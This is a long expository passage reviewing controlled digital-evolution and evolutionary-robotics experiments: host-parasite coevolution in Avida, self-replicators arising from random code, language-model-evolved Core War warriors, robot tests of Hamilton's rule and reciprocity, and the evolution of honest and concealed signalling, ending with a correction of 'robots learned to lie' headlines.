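To find out why something happened, a researcher has to change one condition and run the world again. Ray did this with parasites. He put hosts of 20 sizes in the same memory, with mutation switched off, and after 30 million instructions only eight sizes were left. When he repeated the run with one type of parasite added, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite's own. This suggested that parasites preserve diversity, but it was a single comparison and did not show how they do so.

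### Controlled experiments with parasites in Avida

Researchers took up that question in Avida, a world based on Tierra. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) describes an Avida organism as a sequence of instructions, each of one of 26 types. The organism allocates memory for its offspring, copies itself there and divides. Each organism has private memory and lives in its own cell on a grid, and an offspring replaces whatever occupies the cell where it lands. Fitness still depends on surviving and copying, but the experimenter can influence it by rewarding organisms with extra processor time for doing logic tasks.

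Programs in Avida have private memory, which rules out Tierra's kind of parasite. Parasites in Avida are a separate type of program that lives inside a host and takes part of its processor time. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* notes that free-living organisms in Avida cannot evolve into parasites, or vice versa. Avida therefore cannot show whether parasitism will arise, but it is well suited to studying how parasites affect their hosts.

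*Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity* (Zaman, Devangam and Ofria, 2011) compared populations with and without parasites. Hosts with parasites stayed more diverse over long periods, even after the researchers switched off mutation, so parasites helped to preserve existing variety. They also increased the variety that new mutations produced. Parasites do best by infecting the most common hosts, which gives rare hosts an advantage. In a post for the BEACON Center, Zaman compared the hosts to drivers who leave a congested highway and spread across many detours, because the best detour is the one that fewest others take.

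Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, then tested whether parasites also make their hosts more complex. Hosts obtained resources by performing any of nine logic functions. Avida's only logic operation is NAND, and the researchers measured a function's complexity by how many NANDs it needs. The simplest functions need one. The most complex, EQU, needs five, and the shortest program for it has nearly 20 instructions that must work together. All nine functions earned the same resources, so hosts gained nothing directly from performing a harder one. A parasite could infect a host only if they shared at least one function, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time.

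All populations started with hosts that could perform only NOT, one of the two simplest functions. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them.

This result needs explaining, because hosts could have escaped by switching back and forth between two simple functions. Zaman and colleagues proposed that the parasites kept a kind of "memory" of earlier hosts. Individual parasites often performed four or five functions, including ones that had become rare among hosts, while most hosts performed only one. Returning to an old function was therefore no escape. Hosts had to find a new one, and the simple ones ran out first. The researchers tested this by changing what the parasites could do:

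| Treatment | What happened to the parasites | Complexity of the hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Coevolution | They evolved along with the hosts | Highest |
| Cured | Researchers removed them halfway through | Lower, but above hosts that never had parasites |
| Frozen | Their mix of types stayed as it had been halfway through an earlier run | In between |
| Replayed | Their mix changed as in an earlier run, whatever the hosts did | In between |
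| Challenge | One parasite at a time faced one host, so no variety built up | No different from having no parasites |

The challenge treatment still had rounds of attack and defense, but the extra complexity disappeared without a varied population of parasites, so an arms race was not enough by itself. The frozen and replayed treatments show that variety alone was not enough for the full effect either, since the parasites also had to respond to their current hosts.

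The experiment is weaker evidence about complexity in general, because the researchers chose the nine functions and the rule for infection. When they started with hosts that could perform only EQU, complexity at first fell rapidly as hosts escaped to simpler functions that no parasite yet used. It then stabilized at about the same level as in the original experiment. So parasites pushed hosts toward unused functions, which were usually complex only because the hosts had started with a simple one. Parasites also affected how easily hosts could change functions. Mutations that switched a host from one function to another in a single step were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved without them.

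Parasites can also destroy a population. *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution* describes a 2021 experiment by Hickinbotham and colleagues in a world called Stringmol, where programs can copy other programs but not themselves. Mutation kept producing parasites, which were copied but didn't copy others, and 12 of 20 populations died out. In the other eight, hosts evolved defenses such as copying more slowly or telling parasites apart from their own kind.

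### Between parasitism and mutualism

In principle, a parasite could evolve into a helpful partner. Vertical transmission, in which a guest living inside a host passes its offspring to the host's offspring, might encourage this. A guest that can spread only when its host reproduces benefits from keeping the host healthy. Vostinar and Ofria tested this in 2019 in a world called Symbulation. Each host and guest inherited a tendency that ranged from antagonistic, where guests steal and hosts defend themselves, to mutualistic, where each gives resources to the other.

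*Symbiosis in Digital Evolution* reports that more vertical transmission favored mutualism, but only if the starting population was varied enough. Mutualism never evolved at any transmission rate when all hosts and guests started out antagonistic, and parasitism never evolved when all started out mutualistic. The makeup of the starting population could therefore matter more than the rate of vertical transmission.

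Keeping offspring near their parents made relations between hosts and guests friendlier when vertical transmission was very common or very rare, but less friendly at intermediate rates, where it sometimes turned mutualism into antagonism. In the spatial game models, staying close together mostly helped cooperators because neighbors tended to be of the same type. That reasoning doesn't carry over directly to a host and its guest, because they belong to different species.

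In his doctoral thesis, Zaman (2014) ran a related experiment with real bacteria and a virus that gave them access to an extra food source. He predicted that the virus would become more helpful, but both the virus and the bacteria evolved to cheat.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray and the designers of Avida wrote the first organism by hand, which leaves open whether self-copying programs could arise without a designer. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) credits the computer scientist John Koza with an early demonstration that random search can find them. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) covers all of the roughly 209 billion Avida programs that are eight instructions long, with 26 possible instructions at each position. It counts 914 that copy themselves, or about one in 230 million. When these replicators competed to found a population,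 the winner was one of the three fittest more than half the time.

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without any self-copying programs. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions that moved, changed or copied bytes or controlled loops. In each round, the computer joined pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as one program that could rewrite itself, and cut it apart again. There was no score and no write protection, so a program that could copy itself would overwrite its partner.

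Replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. Takeovers were about as common with random mutation switched off. Only 3 in 1,000 runs had a takeover during the first 128 rounds, so the original random bytes seldom contained a successful replicator. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

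In July 2026, members of the same team at Google revised this explanation. The earlier study had detected replicators only after they took over, and so had combined two events, the appearance of a replicator and its spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, wrote a test that recognizes a single replicator by pairing a program with random partners and checking whether its copies can still copy themselves. They then counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding one:

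| Source of the programs | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |

Interaction was therefore not an especially good way to find replicators. The soup beat completely random bytes, but random bytes that included more instructions were about ten times as efficient as the soup. Changing only 1% of the bytes at a time, using this richer mix, also found replicators slightly faster than the soup. Interaction was still necessary for spreading, since a program that never meets another cannot overwrite it. The 2024 study's 1,000 runs and several controls gave a good estimate of how often takeovers happen, but the study was still partly wrong about the cause.

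The choice of language also mattered, as it had in Tierra. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried the same experiment with SUBLEQ, a language with just one instruction. Replicators they planted in the soup quickly took over, but none arose from random code in billions of executions. One possible reason is length. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language, and both are much longer than the first replicators that arose in the other languages.

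### Core War with a language model

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) returns to Core War and replaces random mutation with a language model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini writes and modifies the programs, known as warriors. The warriors share a memory that holds up to 8,000 instructions. Any warrior can overwrite any other, and a warrior dies when it runs an instruction that halts it.

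In a first experiment, the researchers evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones, but each was specialized and on average beat or tied with only 27.9%. A warrior that the model wrote in one attempt, without evolution, beat 1.7%.

The second experiment was an arms race, run 96 times, each time starting from a different human-written warrior. In each round, the language model evolved a new champion to do well against the starting warrior and all earlier champions. Later champions did better against human-written warriors they had never faced. Champions from different runs also became more alike in which opponents they could beat, though their code did not. This convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs.

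Testing new warriors against old opponents had an effect similar to that of the parasites' memory in Avida. When each new warrior had to beat only the latest champion, the runs produced many cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Testing new warriors against as many as ten earlier champions reduced the number of cycles by 77%.

Unlike Tierra's organisms, these warriors were given an explicit fitness score. At each moment of a battle, the surviving warriors split a fixed reward, so a warrior scored more by outliving the others and by killing them sooner. Old champions never changed in response to new ones, and each run followed a single line of descent. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve side by side in a shared world, which would be closer to the conditions that produced Tierra's parasites.

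## Controlled experiments on helping: relatedness works, reciprocity rarely starts

Researchers could identify a cause in the Avida parasite experiments because the populations with and without parasites were otherwise alike. Researchers have studied helping with the same kind of comparison, using simulated robots instead of programs. Each robot has sensors, two wheels and a small neural network that turns sensor readings into actions. Its genes set the strengths of the network's connections. In a game model, a single gene can code for cooperation, but a robot helps only if its whole network produces that behavior.

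Evolutionary robotics is the field that breeds such robots. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, counts control among its main strengths. The experimenter specifies the first generation, the arena and the rules of selection, and can rerun evolution with one of them changed. The experimenter usually also defines fitness by choosing what to breed for, so Winfield calls the method "robot husbandry".

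### Relatedness among foraging robots

Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe an early experiment in which groups of ten robots pushed tokens to a white wall. A robot could push a small token by itself and earned one point for it. Pushing a large token took at least two robots and earned one point for every member of the group. When the arena held only large tokens, robots evolved to push them together in all 20 populations. When it held both kinds, unrelated robots specialized in small tokens, while clones mostly pushed large ones. A large token was harder to move and earned each pusher no more than a small one, so pushing it left the individual worse off than pushing a small one, even though the group earned ten points instead of one.

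This experiment showed that relatedness matters, but it didn't show how much relatedness helping requires. Waibel and colleagues designed their test of Hamilton's rule to find the exact threshold. They put eight robots and eight food items in a 50 cm by 50 cm arena, where a robot had to find an item and push it to the white wall. Two outputs of the robot's network drove its wheels. A third determined whether it kept the reward of *c* points for a delivered item or gave it up, in which case its seven groupmates split *b* points equally.

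Each population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups. After ten one-minute trials, a robot's chance of reproducing was proportional to its own points, which came from items it kept and items its groupmates shared. Waibel and colleagues combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of *c* to *b*, and ran 20 populations for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations.

To see what Hamilton's rule predicts, suppose that a shared item is worth 7 points, one for each groupmate, and a kept item is worth 1.75, so that *c*/*b* is 0.25. Take a group of seven clones and one unrelated robot. When one of the clones shares an item, 6 of the 7 points go to robots with its own genome. When the odd robot shares, none do. Averaged over the eight robots, the benefit to the sharer's own genome is (7 × 6 + 0)/8 = 5.25 points, which is the same as *rb*, or 0.75 × 7. Sharing therefore beats keeping by 5.25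 points to 1.75. The same calculation works for the other groups:

| Makeup of the group | Relatedness | Points from a shared item that reach the sharer's clones, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Eight clones | 1 | 7 |
| Seven clones and one other | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| Six clones and two others | 0.54 | 3.75 |
| Clones in sets of three, three and two | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Eight unrelated robots | 0 | 0 |

If a kept item is worth 1.75 points, sharing should spread in the first three kinds of group and disappear among unrelated robots. In the groups with sets of three, three and two, it should make no difference whether a robot shares. If a kept item is worth 5.25 points, only groups of eight clones should evolve to share.

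The populations behaved as the rule predicts. The first robots had random genes and shared about half of their food. Sharing then rose to nearly all of it where *r* was greater than *c*/*b*, and fell to nearly none where *r* was smaller. Where the two were equal, the average stayed near one half, but the variance between populations was more than ten times as high as in the other combinations, as expected from random drift when neither choice has an advantage.

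Hamilton's rule correctly predicted whether sharing would spread, even though the robots did not fit two assumptions in its usual derivations: that mutations have small effects and that genes act independently. When Waibel and colleagues tested single mutations in robots from two of the 25 combinations, more than 40% changed foraging performance by over a quarter. In nearly 60% of cases, a mutation's effect depended on the state of another gene.

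### What the design left out

Waibel and colleagues still made the simplifying assumption that costs and benefits add up, so a shared item was worth the same however many other robots were sharing. Van Veelen (2025) notes in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* that theorists agree the classical rule works under this assumption but disagree about what happens without it. The experiment therefore confirmed the rule where most theorists expected it to hold, though with messier genetics than the theory assumes.

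*Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (van Veelen, 2018) gives an example in which the rule fails because cooperation works better when both partners cooperate. Two defectors get 2 points each, and two cooperators get 3 each. If only one cooperates, it gets 0.1 and its partner gets 3.1. Among defectors, a lone cooperator therefore loses 1.9 points (*c*) and gives its partner 1.1 (*b*). Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, then requires a relatedness *r* above 1.7, which is impossible. But a rare cooperator meets another cooperator with probability *r*, so it averages 0.1 + 2.9*r* points, which is more than the defectors' 2 if *r* is above about 0.66. Cooperation can therefore spread among close relatives even though the simple rule predicts that it never will.

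The design also protected helpers in ways that a free-running world would not. The researchers rebuilt the groups in every generation with the intended mix of clones. Robots competed to reproduce with the whole population, so relatives did not crowd each other out as the grazers did. No outsider could enter the arena, and no robot could steal a reward or take more than an equal share. The worst a robot could do was keep its own food, whereas Tierra's parasites and cheaters exploited access to their neighbors' code. Winfield lists sparse environments among the main limitations of evolutionary robotics. The experiment is strong evidence that relatedness caused the sharing, but it doesn't show whether relatedness would stay high if agents could choose their companions.

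### Paired robots with a memory

Unrelated agents cooperate through reciprocity in many game models, but Hammerstein, in *Why Is Reciprocity So Rare in Social Animals?*, reported that three decades of research had identified only a modest number of examples in animals. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, used simulated robots to investigate why.

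Their robots foraged in pairs and earned a point for each food item. Occasionally a robot got stuck and changed color from green to blue. It would eventually break free by itself, but it did so five times as fast if its partner came within a centimeter and stayed there. The partner could not forage while helping. The color change made it obvious when a robot needed help, and partners stayed together for the whole trial, so robots never had to tell individuals apart.

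André and Nolfi first tested robots that had no memory, in populations of 100. They paired each robot with its own clone in ten runs and with unrelated robots in another ten. After 500 generations, clones freed a stuck partner they could see about four times as often as one the researchers had made invisible, so they were seeking out stuck partners. Unrelated robots freed a visible partner only about a seventh as often as an invisible one. They had evolved to keep away from stuck robots, probably because a robot that bumped into one had trouble getting loose.

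The researchers then gave unrelated robots an extra input, a memory neuron, whose value was the fraction of times the robot had received help when stuck. This made reciprocity easier, because the robots did not have to notice help or keep count of it. They only had to evolve to help more when the value was high, and they did not do so in any of ten runs of 2,000 generations each. They helped no more than robots without a memory, and the help they gave did not depend on the help they had received.

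### Breeding a reciprocator

Perhaps such a small network could not produce reciprocity, or perhaps reciprocity brought no advantage in this world. To test the first possibility, André and Nolfi bred robots for reciprocity. They fixed the memory neuron at 0 or 1 for a whole trial, and rewarded robots for helping when it was 1 and penalized them for helping when it was 0. After 1,500 generations they had an efficient robot, which they called Reciprocator, that helped only when its memory neuron was highly active, so the network was capable of reciprocity.

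To find out whether reciprocity paid, they also bred a Selfish robot, which almost never helped, and a Helper, which always did. They paired the three types in every combination and measured the average payoff:

| | With Selfish | With Helper | With Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish earns | 152 | 205 | 160 |
| Helper earns | 132 | 198 | 175 |
| Reciprocator earns | 147 | 203 | 173 |

A lone Reciprocator among Selfish robots earns 147 while they earn 152 with each other. The memory neuron starts each trial at its maximum, so Reciprocator is at first willing to help a partner that will not help in return. But two Reciprocators earn 173 each. If a fraction *x* of the population is Reciprocators and the rest is Selfish, Reciprocators do better on average when

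147(1 − *x*) + 173*x* > 152(1 − *x*) + 160*x*

which is true when *x* is above 5/18, or a little over a quarter. Below that level selection works against them, but only weakly, so in a small population they may still pass it by chance.

André and Nolfi put these payoffs into a game model in which a single mutation could turn any of the three types into any other. In a population of 100, cooperation rose and collapsed in cycles, much as it does in other game models. In a population of 10,000, the types settled into a stable mixture in which most individuals were Reciprocators.

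They also returned to the evolving robots and added about one Reciprocator per generation to populations of 100. Reciprocity persisted in every run, and robots helped considerably more than in the runs without added Reciprocators. This shows that ready-made reciprocators can compete with robots that keep evolving. Because the researchers never stopped adding new ones, the experiment doesn't establish whether a single introduction would have lasted.

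### Why half-formed reciprocity doesn't pay

Reciprocity was possible and could be advantageous, but it never arose on its own. When André and Nolfi examined the populations that had evolved with a memory neuron, they found a few robots whose helping depended on that neuron. All of these robots foraged poorly. Some were so attracted to their partners that they failed to eat, some ran into their partners and could not separate from them, and others were slow to free a stuck partner. Selection kept removing these robots, and they reappeared only through new mutations.

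The bred Reciprocator had none of these faults, but it was genetically far from a selfish robot. To find out how far, the researchers selected for both efficient reciprocity and similarity to the Selfish genome. The 62 reciprocating genomes this produced differed from Selfish at an average of 25 of their 182 connections, and the closest differed at 15. The search doesn't rule out a closer one.

The difficulty is in getting the right fifteen changes. Each connection strength was an eight-digit binary number, and each digit had a 1% chance of flipping, so a typical offspring differed from its parent at about 14 connections. But the chance that an offspring would change at 15 particular connections is about 2 in 10¹⁷, and the new values would also have to be useful. Other sets of changes would probably work too, but the ten runs produced only about two million robots in total.

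Evolution can usually improve a trait in small steps. A slightly better forager eats more and leaves more offspring, which can then improve further. Reciprocity doesn't improve this way because a slightly better reciprocator has no advantage until a good part of the population already reciprocates. Until then, the early mutants' clumsy attempts lower their own fitness and bring nothing in return. André and Nolfi conclude that reciprocity can evolve in such a population only if it appears almost fully formed.

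Game models hide this problem because reciprocity is easy to reach in them. In Lindgren's model, a single mutation can turn "always defect" into Tit for Tat. Among the robots, mutation produced practically no efficient reciprocators, which is an extreme case of García and van Veelen's point about the supply of mutants.

The same obstacle can block cooperation even when nobody gains by cheating. In *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, Bernard, André and Bredeche (2016) had pairs of robots play a version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters can each catch hares alone or catch a stag together. A hare was worth 50 points. A stag was worth 500 to each hunter if both were present at the catch, and nothing to a hunter who caught it alone. Hunting stags therefore scores more on average than hunting hares once more than one in ten potential partners also hunts stags, so three stag hunters are enough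 in the study's populations of 20.

Bernard and colleagues started with populations that had evolved to hunt hares. In a game model where one gene determined the choice of prey, all 30 populations switched to stags. Among the robots, stag hunting evolved in only one population of 30, and even there stags made up less than 30% of the catch. Besides preferring stags, both robots had to arrive at the same one. In runs where cooperation evolved, the two hunters circled each other on the way to the stag, keeping each other in view.

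Pairing every robot with its own clone made cooperation more common, but not by as much as the other experiments might suggest. Stags made up most of the catch in six of 30 populations. A mutant in such a pair always has a partner with the same new tendency, and the two have no conflict of interest, but relatedness did not give them the skill to hunt together. Reducing the number of prey from 18 to 6 also made cooperation more common, probably because two hunters were then more likely to end up at the same animal by accident. With 30 prey, cooperation did not evolve.

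### How reciprocity might start

André and Nolfi describe their result as specific to one robotic setting and point out that some animals do reciprocate, as humans certainly do. They therefore tested two ways reciprocity might get started.

One attempt began with robots that already helped everyone, in the hope that evolution would make their helping conditional. In ten populations of unrelated Helpers, selection quickly reduced helping before this could happen. The other attempt tested Axelrod and Hamilton's suggestion that reciprocity could grow out of recognizing kin. If only some partners are relatives, and relatives are more likely to help, then a partner's help is a clue that it is a relative and worth helping in return. The researchers paired robots with a clone half the time for 1,000 generations, then only with unrelated partners for another 1,000. Reciprocity failed to evolve here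 too. Robots in the same population had become too alike in how much they helped, so receiving help did not reveal who was a relative.

Both attempts supplied helping, but neither gave individuals an advantage for adjusting it to their partner's behavior. *Contingency in the Evolutionary Emergence of Reciprocal Cooperation* (André, 2015) uses mathematical models to work out what else is necessary for reciprocity to emerge. Individuals must vary in their behavior, and some cooperation must already exist for reasons other than reciprocity. Most importantly, some of that cooperation must already depend on what others do.

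Cooperation can become conditional for selfish reasons, so the last condition is not circular. Suppose an animal benefits from working on a shared task only if others work on it too. It then does best to join in when they do and stop when they stop. Once many individuals behave this way, each has a reason to keep working, because stopping would cause its partners to stop too. André uses such conditions to explain where biologists have found reciprocity, such as in mutual grooming among hoofed animals and in human collective action.

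André gives a more detailed example in *Evolutionary parsimony*. An individual can repeatedly invest in a partner without knowing at first what it will get in return. With some partners, the investor benefits automatically. With others, it benefits only if the partner chooses to give something back, and with the rest it never benefits. Because some investments bring automatic benefits, selection favors investing once and continuing only if there is a return. Partners who could give something back now benefit from doing so, because otherwise the investment stops. Each step is useful when it appears, so reciprocity does not have to arise all at once. But André expects this to work only in some cases, depending on which mutations are available. André and Nolfi left testing such scenarios with robots to future work.

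Reciprocity may also be more common in animals than biologists thought, because it can be very hard to observe. Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, analyzed 20 years of observations of superb starlings in Kenya. These birds help feed and defend others' young, and many alternate between breeding and helping during their lives. In 142 of the 528 pairs in which a helper could have been repaid, the researchers saw each bird help the other, on average about nine months apart. Birds in these pairs helped at more than two and a half times the rate of other pairs, even after the researchers accounted for kinship.

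André and Nolfi set out to explain why reciprocity is rare. The starling study weakens the claim that it is rare, but does not contradict their account of why it is hard to start. Superb starlings also favor relatives when they help, and living in larger groups improves their survival, so helping could have evolved for either reason before any of it became reciprocal.

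## Controlled experiments on signalling: when honesty, concealment and deception evolve

Reciprocity failed to start among foraging robots because a half-formed version of it was useless. Communication seems to face the same obstacle, since a signal doesn't help its sender until others respond to it, and a response can't evolve until the signal exists.

In *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014) tested how serious this obstacle is. Their agents lived on a grid with scattered food, and each had a light. In 500 runs that began with agents that neither moved nor used their lights, communication never emerged, although it would have helped them. It could emerge when the agents started with one half of it, either lighting up on food or moving toward lights. Starting with agents that lit up on food worked better, because moving about helps an agent find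 food even if it never follows a light, whereas lighting up gains it nothing until others respond.

These agents had nothing to gain by misleading one another, because only agents with identical inherited settings could see each other's lights. A series of experiments in Lausanne, Switzerland, did not have this restriction. Some of the researchers also ran the robot test of Hamilton's rule, and they again varied relatedness.

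### Food, poison and a blue light

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) put colonies of ten simulated robots in an arena three meters square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off the same red light. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath, which was gray for food and black for poison. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was on the food and lost a point if it was on the poison.

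Each robot could also switch on a ring of blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no direct penalty, but attracting other robots to the food could leave a robot without a place there, because only eight of the ten fitted around it and they sometimes pushed each other away.

The robots' neural networks connected the sensors directly to three outputs, two for driving and one for the light. The 2007 paper reports 30 connections, while Mitri's doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009), reports 33 for the same experiment because it includes a constant input. All populations started with random genes, so the blue light had no meaning at first.

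Floreano and colleagues combined two levels of relatedness with two levels of selection. A colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The parents of the next generation were either the 200 best robots out of 1,000 or all the robots in the 20 best colonies out of 100. For each combination, 20 populations evolved for 500 generations, and another 20 did so with their lights disabled:

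| Colony members | Parents of the next generation | What evolved | Performance compared with disabled lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Honest signals | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | Honest signals | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Honest signals | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Light mostly away from the food | Lower |

Mitri puts the gains at 7% to 17% and the loss at 4.7%. So either high relatedness or colony selection was enough for honest signals to evolve, just as either can be enough for food sharing to evolve.

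### Inferior conventions

Honest signals took two forms. Of the 20 populations with clones and colony selection, 12 evolved to light up near the food and approach blue light. The other eight evolved to light up near the poison, and in seven of these the robots avoided blue light. Populations that signaled food scored higher on average, 259.6 against 197.0. Floreano and colleagues suggest this is because a robot can keep signaling while it feeds, and its blue light stays visible when the crowd around the food blocks the food's red light.

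Nevertheless, none of these populations changed its convention in the last 200 generations. Suppose a colony's robots light up blue at the poison and avoid blue light. If a mutation makes them light up at the food instead, their signal keeps other robots away from the food. If a mutation makes them approach blue light instead, the signal draws them to the poison. Switching helps only if the signal and the response change together.

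Three populations of clones under individual selection and one of unrelated robots under colony selection switched from signaling poison, the weaker convention, to signaling food during the last 200 generations. They presumably had less to lose by disrupting a signal they seldom used. Poison signalers lit up when they detected poison only 18% of the time in the first group and 24% in the second, compared with 82% among clones under colony selection.

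Which signaling convention is inferior can also depend on the test. In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller bred groups of 20 cloned robots. The robots could emit two colors of light and could detect food only when on top of it. After 1,000 generations, robots in 11 populations used one color on the food and were otherwise mostly dark. In the other nine, they also used the second color away from the food to signal that there was none. The two kinds of population began to diverge within ten generations, though their environments were identical.

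The one-signal populations scored higher on average, at 0.196 against 0.168 for the two-signal populations. Wischmann and colleagues then mixed ten robots from one population with ten from another, for every pair of populations. The one-signal robots' scores fell by 44% and the two-signal robots' by 16%, so the two-signal robots did better in the mixed groups, at 0.14 against 0.111. Neither kind had evolved to compete with robots from other populations, and their difference in robustness was a side effect of which mutations happened to come first.

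The initial mix of strategies also matters when signalers can gain by cheating. *When honesty and cheating pay off* simulated such a game, and populations ended up with honest signaling, cheating or no signaling, depending on the payoffs and on which strategies were present at the start.

### Why robots followed a misleading light

In all 20 populations of unrelated robots under individual selection, the robots tended to light up far from the food. In 17 of these populations they still approached blue light, although ignoring or avoiding it would seem better.

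Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, traced the robots' attraction to blue light to the first few generations. In their first experiment, each robot's light was on at random half of the time, and this could not evolve. Once robots could find the food and stay there, there was more blue light near it. The light had become a cue, meaning that it informed others without having evolved to do so. By the tenth generation, robots had evolved to approach it. In tests with a single lit robot, approaches eventually outnumbered retreats by about 20 in every 100 trials. The response therefore evolved before there was any signal, as in the easier of Blythe and Scott-Phillips's two routes.

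To measure how informative the light was, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them from most to least blue light. They then calculated how often the food lay in each, as fractions *p*₁ to *p*₄, and from these the uncertainty *H* and the information *I*:

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃ + *p*₄ ln *p*₄)

*I* = (ln 4 − *H*) / ln 4

If the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, *H* is ln 4 and *I* is 0. If the food is always in the same quarter, such as the brightest, *I* is 1. Even a modest value can be useful to a robot. For example, *I* is 0.12 if the food is in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

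In a second experiment, the robots' use of their lights could evolve. Robots again lit up about half the time at first, and *I* rose to 0.12 by generation 16. But a robot that lit up while feeding now attracted competitors. Robots evolved to use their lights less, especially near the food, and the information dropped sharply over the next 30 generations. From generation 53 on, they lit up less near the food than near the poison or (in all but one generation) elsewhere.

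### Why concealment stayed incomplete

The light never became completely uninformative. Between generations 36 and 500, approaches still outnumbered retreats by about 6 in every 100 trials. Mitri and colleagues explain this by a feedback between the two behaviors:

1. When the light is informative, robots evolve to follow it.
2. When many robots follow it, lighting up near the food attracts competitors, so selection favors staying dark there.
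3. When most robots stay dark near the food, the light becomes less informative, and robots evolve to follow it less.
4. When few robots follow it, lighting up near the food costs little, so selection against doing so weakens and mutation can reintroduce it.

The populations settled at a balance between weak selection and new mutations, so individuals varied widely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third of robots avoided blue light, while another third were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

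The evidence for the feedback is reasonably good but uneven. Selection against lighting up near the food was significantly stronger when robots were more attracted to light in only 11 of the 20 populations, and the average correlation was a weak 0.13. The researchers also cut the rates of mutation and crossover a hundredfold from generation 250 on. Robots then lit up near the food a third less often, so mutation had been maintaining some of the light. But the light remained as informative as before, because robots with fewer harmful mutations foraged better and more of them gathered at the food, which made up for each one lighting up less often.

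Concealment can go further when signaling uses energy, as it does in *Emergence of Swarming Behavior*, another simulation of foraging agents. When the researchers altered five agents to stay silent, these agents' descendants gradually replaced the signalers, and the population stopped forming clusters. Staying silent saves energy even when no other agent responds to signals. In the Lausanne experiment, emitting light used no energy, so staying dark lost most of its advantage once few robots followed the light.

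Having lights reduced colony performance by 4.7%. In her thesis, Mitri attributes the loss to the 2.3% of robots that were most strongly attracted to or repelled by blue light. They scored 0.01 on average, while robots with the best level of attraction scored 0.29. But even if these robots had scored zero, they could have lowered the average by only 2.3%, so they seem to account for about half of the loss.

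### Degrees of relatedness

The 2007 experiment tested only clones and unrelated robots. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) added intermediate levels of relatedness, using groups of eight robots with the same five mixtures of clones as in the food-sharing experiment. They always selected the best individuals and ran 30 populations at each level. They measured signal reliability with the formula for *I*, leaving out moments when a robot could see no blue light.

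Reliability rose with relatedness (correlation 0.58). The change was more gradual than in the food-sharing experiment, where behavior switched sharply where Hamilton's rule predicted, because the researchers had fixed the costs and benefits. The difference may arise because the cost of a signal here depended on how many robots it attracted and how crowded the food already was.

Foraging performance also rose with relatedness, up to a relatedness of 0.75. To check that signaling was responsible, the researchers repeated the experiment with robots that could not see blue light, and the relationship between relatedness and performance disappeared.

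These blind robots also provided a baseline. Their lights could not affect other robots, so selection did not act on them, but they still revealed some information about where the food was because robots gathered there. Among unrelated robots that could see, the lights were less reliable than this baseline. This is strong evidence that selection had reduced the information, since a failure to evolve signals would have left it at the level of the blind robots.

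How often robots signaled was a poor guide to how honest they were. Groups of clones performed better the more they used their lights, while groups of unrelated robots performed worse, and there was no clear relationship at the three levels of relatedness in between. Biologists often use signal frequency to estimate honesty in animals because they cannot easily measure what the receivers perceive.

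In case the result depended on signalling carrying no penalty, the researchers also deducted 0.04 points from a robot's score for each time step its light was on. Reliability still rose with relatedness. Because the penalty was the same for every robot, this did not test the handicap principle, which holds that a signal of quality stays honest if high-quality individuals lose less by producing it.

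### Whether to call it deception

The experiments became famous as a story about lying. Popular Science (2009) reported that robots "designed to cooperate" had "learned to lie to each other" to hoard a resource. Similar headlines included Abrams's *Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie* and Live Science's *Robots Learn to Lie*. A Slashdot post by garlicnation, *Robots Learn To Lie*, quoted Gizmodo's account, in which "lying cheats" signaled food when they found poison and sent other robots to their "battery-death".

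Most of this is wrong. Each robot's connections stayed the same throughout its life, so no robot learned anything and only the population changed. The robots in question came from populations in which individuals competed to reproduce, and nobody had designed them to cooperate. Poison lowered their scores but did not kill them. They mainly turned off their lights at the food, and did not single out the poison and advertise it as food. Evolution took place entirely in simulation, though the researchers later loaded evolved genomes into real robots, which behaved in the same way.

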